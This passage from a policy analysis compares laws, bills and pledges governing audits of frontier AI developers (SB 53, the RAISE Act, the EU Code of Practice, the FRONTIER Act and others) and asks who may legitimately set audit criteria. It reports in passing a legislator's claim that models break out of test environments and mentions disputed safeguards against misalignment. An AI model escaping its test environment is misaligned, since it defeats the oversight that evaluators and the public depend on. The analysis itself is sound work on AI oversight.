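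Compliance reviews could also catch serious failures. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who checked whether the promised safeguards were running might have found the gap sooner, without any advance in the science of AI risk.

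Compliance reviews can favor companies that promise little. Suppose one developer makes 40 specific promises and keeps 37, while another makes four vague ones and keeps them all. The second gets a clean report, although the first may be much safer. If customers and investors reward clean reports, the first developer has a reason to delete the three promises it broke. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had already become weaker without a clear justification, and Anthropic later dropped its general promise of adequate safeguards.

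*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should first produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists could then check the investigators' judgment, and companies could learn from each other and work toward common standards.

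This objection is strong for a claim such as "the risk of misalignment is low", which Jurkovic and colleagues could neither confirm with confidence nor refute. It is weaker for a promise to test every model before release or to run a classifier on all traffic, because a reviewer can check either one against the company's records. Reviewers could start with these promises and publish the results beside the framework's score on a common set of criteria, so that readers can see when a developer with a clean report had promised almost nothing. The scoring would require no extra access, since SaferAI produced its scores from public documents.

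## Laws and agreements that decide what frontier audits measure against

Until recently, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework faced bad publicity at most. Several governments have now made such promises enforceable, and members of Congress have proposed going further. Some of these arrangements still let the developer write the criterion that the government enforces, while others would have a government agency write the criterion or approve each model.

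### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover subjects including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the law does not set the capability thresholds themselves.

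The law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes the company's policy a legal duty. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. But it does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would often have to learn of a breach from an employee, a journalist or the company itself.

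The developer can still rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore loosen a security standard shortly before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and explain the change afterwards.

The company also chooses which of its documents the law applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate frontier compliance framework for SB 53, so breaching its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

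New York's legislature originally wrote an adequacy standard itself. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The phrase is vague, but courts have long decided what counts as an unreasonable risk in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version drops the ban and follows California's approach instead.

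New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. In both states, however, developers decide what to commit to in their frameworks.

### The complaint against OpenAI

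In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking both its Preparedness Framework and SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project said that under the framework this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

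OpenAI denied breaking the law and replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High hacking skill with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and as of early December 2026 no public ruling or penalty appears to have settled the matter.

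Both sides could accept the cybersecurity rating and still disagree about whether the framework set one condition or two, so better tests would not necessarily have resolved this dispute. Even an auditor with complete access to OpenAI's systems would have had to interpret the disputed sentence before deciding whether the company had complied with it.

When an insurance policy is unclear, courts often interpret it in favor of the policyholder because the insurer drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a developer that benefits from an ambiguity has little reason to remove it. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking the developer to write down its interpretation before the tests begin, much as a bias auditor should name the fairness metric before seeing the results.

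### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025 gives them one way to show they have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the code, signatories write their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", but they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain why the criteria are appropriate and leave a safety margin. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find anyone qualified.

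The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives each signatory's framework and a report on each model. A company does not need the Office to approve its criteria before it releases a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model, require stronger safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office considers a company's criteria too lax to meet the legal duty, the company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it followed them. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

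A company's framework might promise stronger safeguards once a model "substantially helps" people build biological weapons, without explaining how the company will measure that help. California's attorney general would have to prove that the company broke this promise. The AI Office could object to the promise itself because it sets no measurable level of risk.

### State audit laws

Three states passed laws on third-party audits of frontier developers in 2026, but only Illinois made the audits compulsory. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes the different measures:

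- Illinois: SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and the publication of results.
- California: SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia: HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law.

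Illinois developers must publish and annually update a framework covering catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance. The Transparency Coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. The audit adds a regular outside check to California's approach, but the developer still writes much of what the auditor checks.

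California's two new laws address lenient auditing, a problem that BABL AI's staff described among hiring auditors. A registry could exclude some unqualified firms, and common procedures would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. Neither would make a vague safety framework more demanding. For now, the main general reference is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework, released in 2023 before any frontier developer had published a capability threshold.

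### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. It set no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed in December:

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
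|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

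An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. In that month, the auditor could confirm that the company has formed its safety team and published its roadmap, and check the company against its existing framework. That check would be useful because SB 53 makes many such frameworks enforceable. The auditor could also measure how well the current controls perform, but nobody could yet say whether they meet the accord's minimum standards.

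Early measurements could influence the standards a company sets. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a company's classifier blocks 93% of dangerous requests. The company would pass without changing anything if it then set its minimum at 90%, but would have to improve if it chose 95%. Since the standards are internal, the company can choose either number. An auditor who helped choose the minimum would later be checking their own work.

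An auditor could guard against this by recording the measurements before the company sets the standard and publishing both, with their dates. Readers could then see whether the standard required any improvement. Stan points out that the accord also sets no date for finishing the audits. An auditor could therefore wait until February and begin with the standards already set. Unlike Meta in its housing case, the companies do not have to negotiate their standards with the government or answer to a court.

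### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the US House of Representatives. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as the lead sponsors. The bill would have required a compliance review and an adequacy review, and assigned each to a different kind of reviewer.

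The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and on serious incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need an independent verification organization, a private body that the government would license to assess frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies fall in the top tier.

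Each year, an auditor would examine a developer's internal controls, report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, and describe any material deviations. The developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises, but would have to provide access to the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needed. It would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

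A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks after inviting public comments. The bill lists subjects the requirements would have to cover, such as how a developer identifies its risk thresholds. It does not set the thresholds, so a framework could contain every required part and still allow too much risk.

The verification organization would address that problem by assessing whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this division of labor in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* because verifiers can change their methods as models improve, while Congress would struggle to keep detailed technical rules up to date.

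### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each. This gives an adequacy reviewer a legal definition of how much risk is too much, which METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The definition also makes the acceptable risk depend on how useful the model is.

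Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple calculation the benefits are six times the expected loss. A second model is just as dangerous but would bring only $20 billion in benefits. Its developer would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe below 0.4% for the benefits to exceed the expected loss. Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only the second would need stronger safeguards.

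Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about these numbers, because the definition does not put a value on a human life or say whether a model gets full credit for benefits that a rival's model already provides. It also allows one group to receive the benefits while another bears the risk. Under the June discussion draft, by contrast, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have set the acceptable level with help from other agencies and outside experts, according to the *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

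Under the July bill, Congress would define the goal, and each private body applying for a license would propose a plan for measuring it, with its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation.

That is a demanding condition for a license. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If the Under Secretary took the condition literally, there might be no qualified applicants at first. The adequacy reviews would then not begin, because the bill's deadline for them runs from the day the first verifier with capacity is licensed.

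### What a verifier could do about a bad result

A verification organization would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to assess whether the response was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report again within a week.

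The U.S. House of Representatives' July text sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that deny the verifier access, fail to respond or withhold required reports. It does not list having an inadequate framework or rejecting the verifier's advice as a violation. Regulations could have required corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, a developer could disagree with the advice, say so on time and continue, as Upstart did when its monitor recommended a fairer lending model.

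As an exception for emergencies, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order to do so would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

The bill gives verifiers reasons to be both strict and lenient. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer would choose its verifier, and there would be very few customers. If one organization served all five of the largest companies and each paid the same fee, losing one client would cost it a fifth of its income from them. The bill would require the government to write conflict-of-interest rules and study the market every year. It would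 also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

### Trahan's revision

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would still have let states regulate how people use AI models, but not how companies develop them. Illinois's audit requirement could have been at risk.

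Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. A full revision followed by early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compared it with the two other main frontier AI bills. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan is still talking to him.

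Independent organizations would still do the evaluations, and the government could still block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version also had binding rules, but they covered what a framework must contain and who must review it. For auditors, the most immediate change is that a state could keep its own, stricter criterion alongside the federal one.

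### Government standards and government approval

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want the government to write the standard. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) had asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government.

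Their SAFE AI Act, which they have since released as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for some unintended harm their models caused to others.

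These evaluators would not need to judge compliance and adequacy separately, as a company's auditor does. If the standard reflects how much risk the government will accept, a model that complies is adequate by that standard. But the standard could be wrong, and a government that underestimated a danger would apply the same mistake to every developer. Several verifiers using different methods might catch the mistake.

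The draft would also let CAISI require a company to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used in development. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" as well. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on how fast models improve would be easy to check only if everyone agreed how to measure capability. Suppose a company promises that its models will improve by no more than 20% in six months. If a model's score on a coding test rises from 50% to 60%, its failure rate falls from 50% to 40%, and both are changes of 20%. But if a later model's score rises from 90% to 95%, the score increases by less than 6% while the failure rate halves, so whether the company kept its promise depends on which measure is used.

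Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, the new standards would not apply to most developers' models until July 2028, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which each advanced model needs government approval before release. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the developer could not disagree with the findings and release the model anyway. If the government is slow, the model stays unreleased until an official approves it, whereas under a power to block, an official has to act in time to stop the release.

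Audit standards are not necessarily independent just because a government wrote them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted a model released quickly could pressure the people who judge it.

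### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has also tried to influence what the law will require of it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws because its wording was too imprecise.

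Both Anthropic's bill and the July FRONTIER Act used imminent catastrophic risk as the test for stopping a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would make the finding and the developer would have to stop while it contested the order, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a judge first. When the evidence is uncertain, as it was in METR's reviews, that difference could decide whether a model stays in use.

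In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. An auditor could easily check the length of the wait, but would first need a definition of "much stronger".

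### Laws, pledges and proposals compared

As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. The accord is a voluntary pledge, and the EU code is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law.

| Arrangement | Status | Who writes the criterion | What an outsider checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Developer | No audit required; the attorney general can examine whether the developer kept its framework | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
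| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Developer | No audit required; a state office oversees developers | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | Developer, within limits set by the code | Evaluators test models; the AI Office can also judge the criteria | Required safeguards, withdrawal, fines |
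| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, passed in 2026 | Developer | Whether the developer follows its safety protocols and the law | Publication of audit results |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Developer | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Developer for compliance; Congress and a licensed verifier for adequacy | Compliance with the framework, and whether it is adequate | Published reports, penalties for obstruction, emergency orders |
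| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards | Verifiers evaluate developers | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approves each model | Verifiers test models | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Government evaluators test models against its standards | Secretary of Commerce can block release |
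| Anthropic's leaked bill | Private draft | Imminent catastrophic risk is the test for blocking a model | Evaluators work without a license | Government must persuade a court |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Not settled | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government can block risky training |

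## Who may legitimately set the criteria, and who can dispute them

Current laws and bills assign the job of writing audit criteria to legislatures, regulators, private verifiers or developers. Each has some claim to the job, but the claims rest on different ideas of what entitles anyone to set limits for other people.

### Four sources of legitimacy

A person or institution can legitimately set a criterion if the people whom the criterion binds or protects have good reason to accept that person's or institution's right to set it. This right does not depend on the criterion's quality. For example, an elected council has the right to set a fire code even if its code is poor and someone without that right could write a better one.

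Democratic authority is the most familiar source of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept rules as rightful when they believe the institutions making them represent the public they belong to, and that good performance alone does not earn this acceptance. It recommends making AI rules in institutions that people already see as representative, and showing clearly who wrote the rules.

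The other sources are expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest, and a voice for the people affected. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) want both the people who benefit from a model and the people it harms to help decide what auditors examine. They observe that people harmed by algorithms rarely help write standards.

The four sources can support different choices of who should set the criteria. Suppose someone has to decide how much help with virology a model may give before its developer must add safeguards.

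| Source of legitimacy | Author it favors | What that author may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic authority | A legislature, or an agency following its instructions | Detailed knowledge of the model |
| Expertise | The developer's own scientists | Independence from the company's profits |
| Freedom from conflict of interest | Scientists with no stake in the company | Access to the model and a mandate from voters |
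| A voice for those affected | A panel that includes residents, doctors and vaccine researchers | Technical knowledge and the power to enforce |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance arrangements from strong to failing. An arrangement fails if private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorization or accountability to the people affected. It is strained if, for example, a democratic body has delegated the decision to an undemocratic one. An arrangement that let a developer alone decide how much risk of a biological attack the public should bear would arguably fail. California's legislature, through SB 53, has required developers to write safety frameworks, which would move the arrangement up to strained.

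### Five tests of contestability

A legitimate author can still be impossible to challenge. The same paper assesses accountability separately, using three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the people in charge must provide information, there must be a debate, and someone must pass judgment. For an audit criterion, these conditions can be divided into five tests:

- Notice: can people find the criterion, and can they learn that someone has used it in a decision about them?
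- Standing: can they bring a challenge themselves, or does only an official have that right?
- Reasons: does the author have to explain the criterion and answer objections?
- Neutral forum: does someone other than the author decide the dispute?
- Remedy: can that person or body change the criterion, enforce it or compensate someone?

Failing one test can make passing the others worthless. New Yorkers have a right to complain about violations of the city's hiring law, but most of the State Comptroller's test calls never reached the department that handles complaints.

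*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends public input before a rule is adopted, reasons in accessible language, scheduled dates for amendments, and a way to petition for changes, with a duty to respond. These measures would help with notice, standing and reasons, but petitioners would still lack a neutral forum if whoever wrote the rule also decided their petitions.

### The argument against self-written thresholds

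A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that the companies that build frontier models also decide what counts as passing, whereas Boeing would not be the only one to judge a structural problem it found while testing an aircraft. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organization Humane Intelligence, likewise criticized companies that write their own tests and grade themselves. The argument has four steps:

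1. Nobody should judge a matter by rules of their own making.
2. Frontier developers write their own capability thresholds.
3. An audit against those thresholds therefore judges a developer by its own rules.
4. Such an audit has no authority.

Developers write the capability thresholds used to audit them, but that does not by itself disqualify the thresholds as audit criteria. Accountants and software auditors often work from criteria that the audited company wrote.

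In most of these cases, however, a dissatisfied reader can go elsewhere, as when a buyer who finds a supplier's specification too lax chooses another supplier. Weil (2026) makes a similar point in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* about Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company that tests products for safety. Manufacturers pay for the tests, but the system works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they want the tests to be strict. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are neither developers nor customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack by someone else's model.

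The premise is more convincing if narrowed to the claim that nobody should have the final say on how much risk they may impose on people who have not agreed to it. Developers make this kind of decision when they set a capability threshold for biological weapons.

Defenders of the developers reply that nobody else knows the models as well. This is a good reason to have developers measure the risk and help draft the criterion. Suppose a company's scientists estimate that releasing a model without extra safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. They may well be best placed to make that estimate, but they cannot determine from their knowledge of biology whether the public should accept the increase. They also work for a company that would profit from a low estimate, so someone else should check it.

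Another reply is that outside standards are not ready. CDT reports little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise, and the Frontier Model Forum expects longer-term standards to develop alongside the science of evaluation. Manheim and colleagues want outside standards, but they supply some of the best evidence for this reply. They argue that an audit standard written for ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had changed both the underlying model and the ways people could use it. No internal audit of the underlying model predicted AutoGPT, a program that made language models carry out multi-step plans.

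But the developers' thresholds are immature for the same reasons. Anthropic has admitted that some of its early ones were guesses. The state of the science supports using temporary criteria and revising them often, whoever writes them.

An auditor who applies a developer's own thresholds has the authority to judge whether the developer kept its commitments, but not to declare the remaining risk acceptable to everyone else.

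### The argument for discrimination law

Bias auditors seem to be in a stronger position, for reasons that can also be set out in steps:

1. A criterion is legitimate if an elected legislature enacts it, independent courts apply it, and injured people can invoke it.
2. Discrimination law meets all three conditions.
3. Bias auditors take their criteria from discrimination law.
4. Their criteria are therefore legitimate.

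One objection is that agencies can reverse the law in practice, as US agencies did with several disparate impact rules in 2025 and 2026. This is a serious problem for criteria that exist only in regulations or depend on official enforcement, but less so for Title VII, whose test is in the statute.

A more damaging objection is that private parties write many of the criteria auditors apply. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines two laws on online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which require companies to assess the risks of their algorithms but do not specify how. By recognizing certain people as auditors, these laws also give them authority over the questions the laws leave open. Terzis and colleagues fear that large, traditional auditing firms will answer these questions with standardized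 routines that undermine the laws' aims.

Hiring audits have had a similar problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of the hiring software company Pymetrics in which Pymetrics helped decide what questions the auditors would ask. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, commissioned an audit that examined the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. No legislature chose these limits, so they lack the legitimacy of discrimination law.

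Raji and colleagues suggest narrowing audits by starting from existing law. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act's ban on intentional discrimination, rather than whether the platform is biased. The auditor would still have to choose methods, but could trace the question to a statute.

Few people learn that an algorithm judged them, so the right to invoke the law may be of little use. Raji and colleagues report that organizations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, and that people who do notice a problem often struggle to describe it or find evidence. Complaints can also give a distorted picture. For example, residents of low-income and minority communities are less likely to report street problems to city hotlines. But complaints still have some value, since those about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections.

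The argument establishes the legitimacy of the statute and of any part of an audit that follows it closely, but not of everything an auditor does in the name of discrimination law.

### Standards set by government

In September 2026, senators were discussing a legal duty for AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking these steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft bill would also override state AI laws.

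On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for something firmer. The signatories to the letter, which ARI published, included Consumer Reports, the democracy group Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the research organization FAR.AI. They made three main requests:

- The government, not AI companies, should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI.
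- Audits should be mandatory and independent.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

They argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether developers were keeping even their own commitments. In their view, voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

The strongest argument for government standards is consent. People who would suffer from an attack can vote for the legislators who decide how much risk to accept, but they have no vote on a company's board. A government can also bind every developer at once, so a careful developer would not lose customers to a rival with weaker rules. That would answer much of Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to have adequate safeguards in place first. The letter's signatories are not the only supporters of government standards.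 *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that, after the November elections, the coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set such standards.

The main weakness of government standards is a lack of expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had no financial stake in the results, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring them only after outside researchers published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial systems. The institute then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Government standards therefore work better if outsiders can also run their own tests and publish what they find.

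### Competing verifiers

The nonprofit Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation want to combine public goals with private expertise. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023, called "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcome developers must achieve, and licensed private organizations would compete to verify that developers have achieved it.

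Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* centers on the idea that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate parties. It compares three proposals from mid-2026 on this point. A House discussion draft and Anthropic's policy framework both proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, set the safety outcomes, while OpenAI proposed that it set only the audit methods. Fathom prefers outcome standards because they define what is safe enough, while method standards define only how to measure safety.

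Supporters expect competition to improve the methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that verifiers would build a track record, that licensing would attract engineers from AI companies and experts from the insurance industry, and that the threat of losing a license would deter shoddy work. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top" in evaluation. The licensing system combines three of the four sources of legitimacy, since elected officials set the goal, experts choose the methods, and the tester is separate from the builder.

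The separation is weaker if the developer chooses and pays the tester. Weil compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for the agency most likely to approve them. King thinks no developer would want a verifier that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid one known for being strict.

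The evidence from other industries favors Weil. Raji and colleagues collected several studies:

- In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common pool of money distributed by the government paid them than when the audited firms did.
- Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their vehicle, and owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones.
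- In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

None of these studies involved AI, but the incentives are similar. The randomized trial also suggests a remedy in which the verifiers stay private but a public body assigns and pays them. That would give up part of the market King wants, because verifiers would compete for the public body's approval instead of the developers'. They could still compete on accuracy if the public body gave more work to those with good records.

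Fathom concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk. Yet it welcomed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have relied on such a market for mandatory checks. It praised the bill for setting a single public standard and letting the government revoke licenses, but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

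Weil also doubts that licensing can keep verifiers honest. An agency able to spot a lenient verifier would need technical experts and the independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such an agency, it would have less reason to hire private verifiers. This objection is good but overstated, because checking a sample of a verifier's work takes fewer staff than doing all of it, and the agency could also look for verifiers whose clients later had serious incidents.

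### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers check them. UL began this way in 1894, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Insurers have reason to judge a developer's risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate it and lose the client if they overestimate it.

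This works only for losses the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer has $20 billion in capital, and a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $5 billion. But the insurer can't lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss is $20 million. A premium based on that amount would reflect only 0.4% of the expected loss to society.

Weil acknowledges this and would add public oversight for extreme risks and require insurers to disclose their risk assessments. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear reactor owners must. Under his proposal, the insurer would write safety conditions into its contract with the developer. These conditions would serve as audit criteria, and the insurer would have good reason to set them well, but members of the public might have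 no right to see or challenge them.

### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to develop and update AI audit standards. They consider one-time efforts to write standards harmful, because these produce a confusing collection of documents that soon go out of date and that nobody has the authority to replace.

They draw on several industries with established standard-setters and inspectors, and Raji and colleagues add evidence about the people who oversee auditors.

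| Field | Practice | Lesson for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting rules | The Financial Accounting Standards Board issues guidance when new questions arise | Keep the author of the criterion in permanent session |
| Financial auditors | After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors | Inspect the auditors as well as the companies |
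| Workplace safety | The US regulator publishes letters interpreting its rules for new cases | Settle ambiguities openly |
| Medicines | The US regulator inspects drug makers regularly and makes the results public | Publish findings on a regular schedule |
| Aviation and nuclear power | Regulators also examine how seriously staff take safety | Audit the organization as well as the product |

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. A board that issued interpretations could have settled the meaning before OpenAI released the model.

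A board could also reduce the damage from fixed numerical limits. When a rule sets a maximum and compliance costs money, companies tend to move as close to it as they can. If a regulator allows a model to answer 5% of dangerous requests, a developer whose model answers 2% could save money by weakening its safeguards and still comply. Manheim and colleagues therefore prefer broad principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, with some minimum rules that the board can adapt. Public tests are also weaker because their questions can end up in a model's training data.

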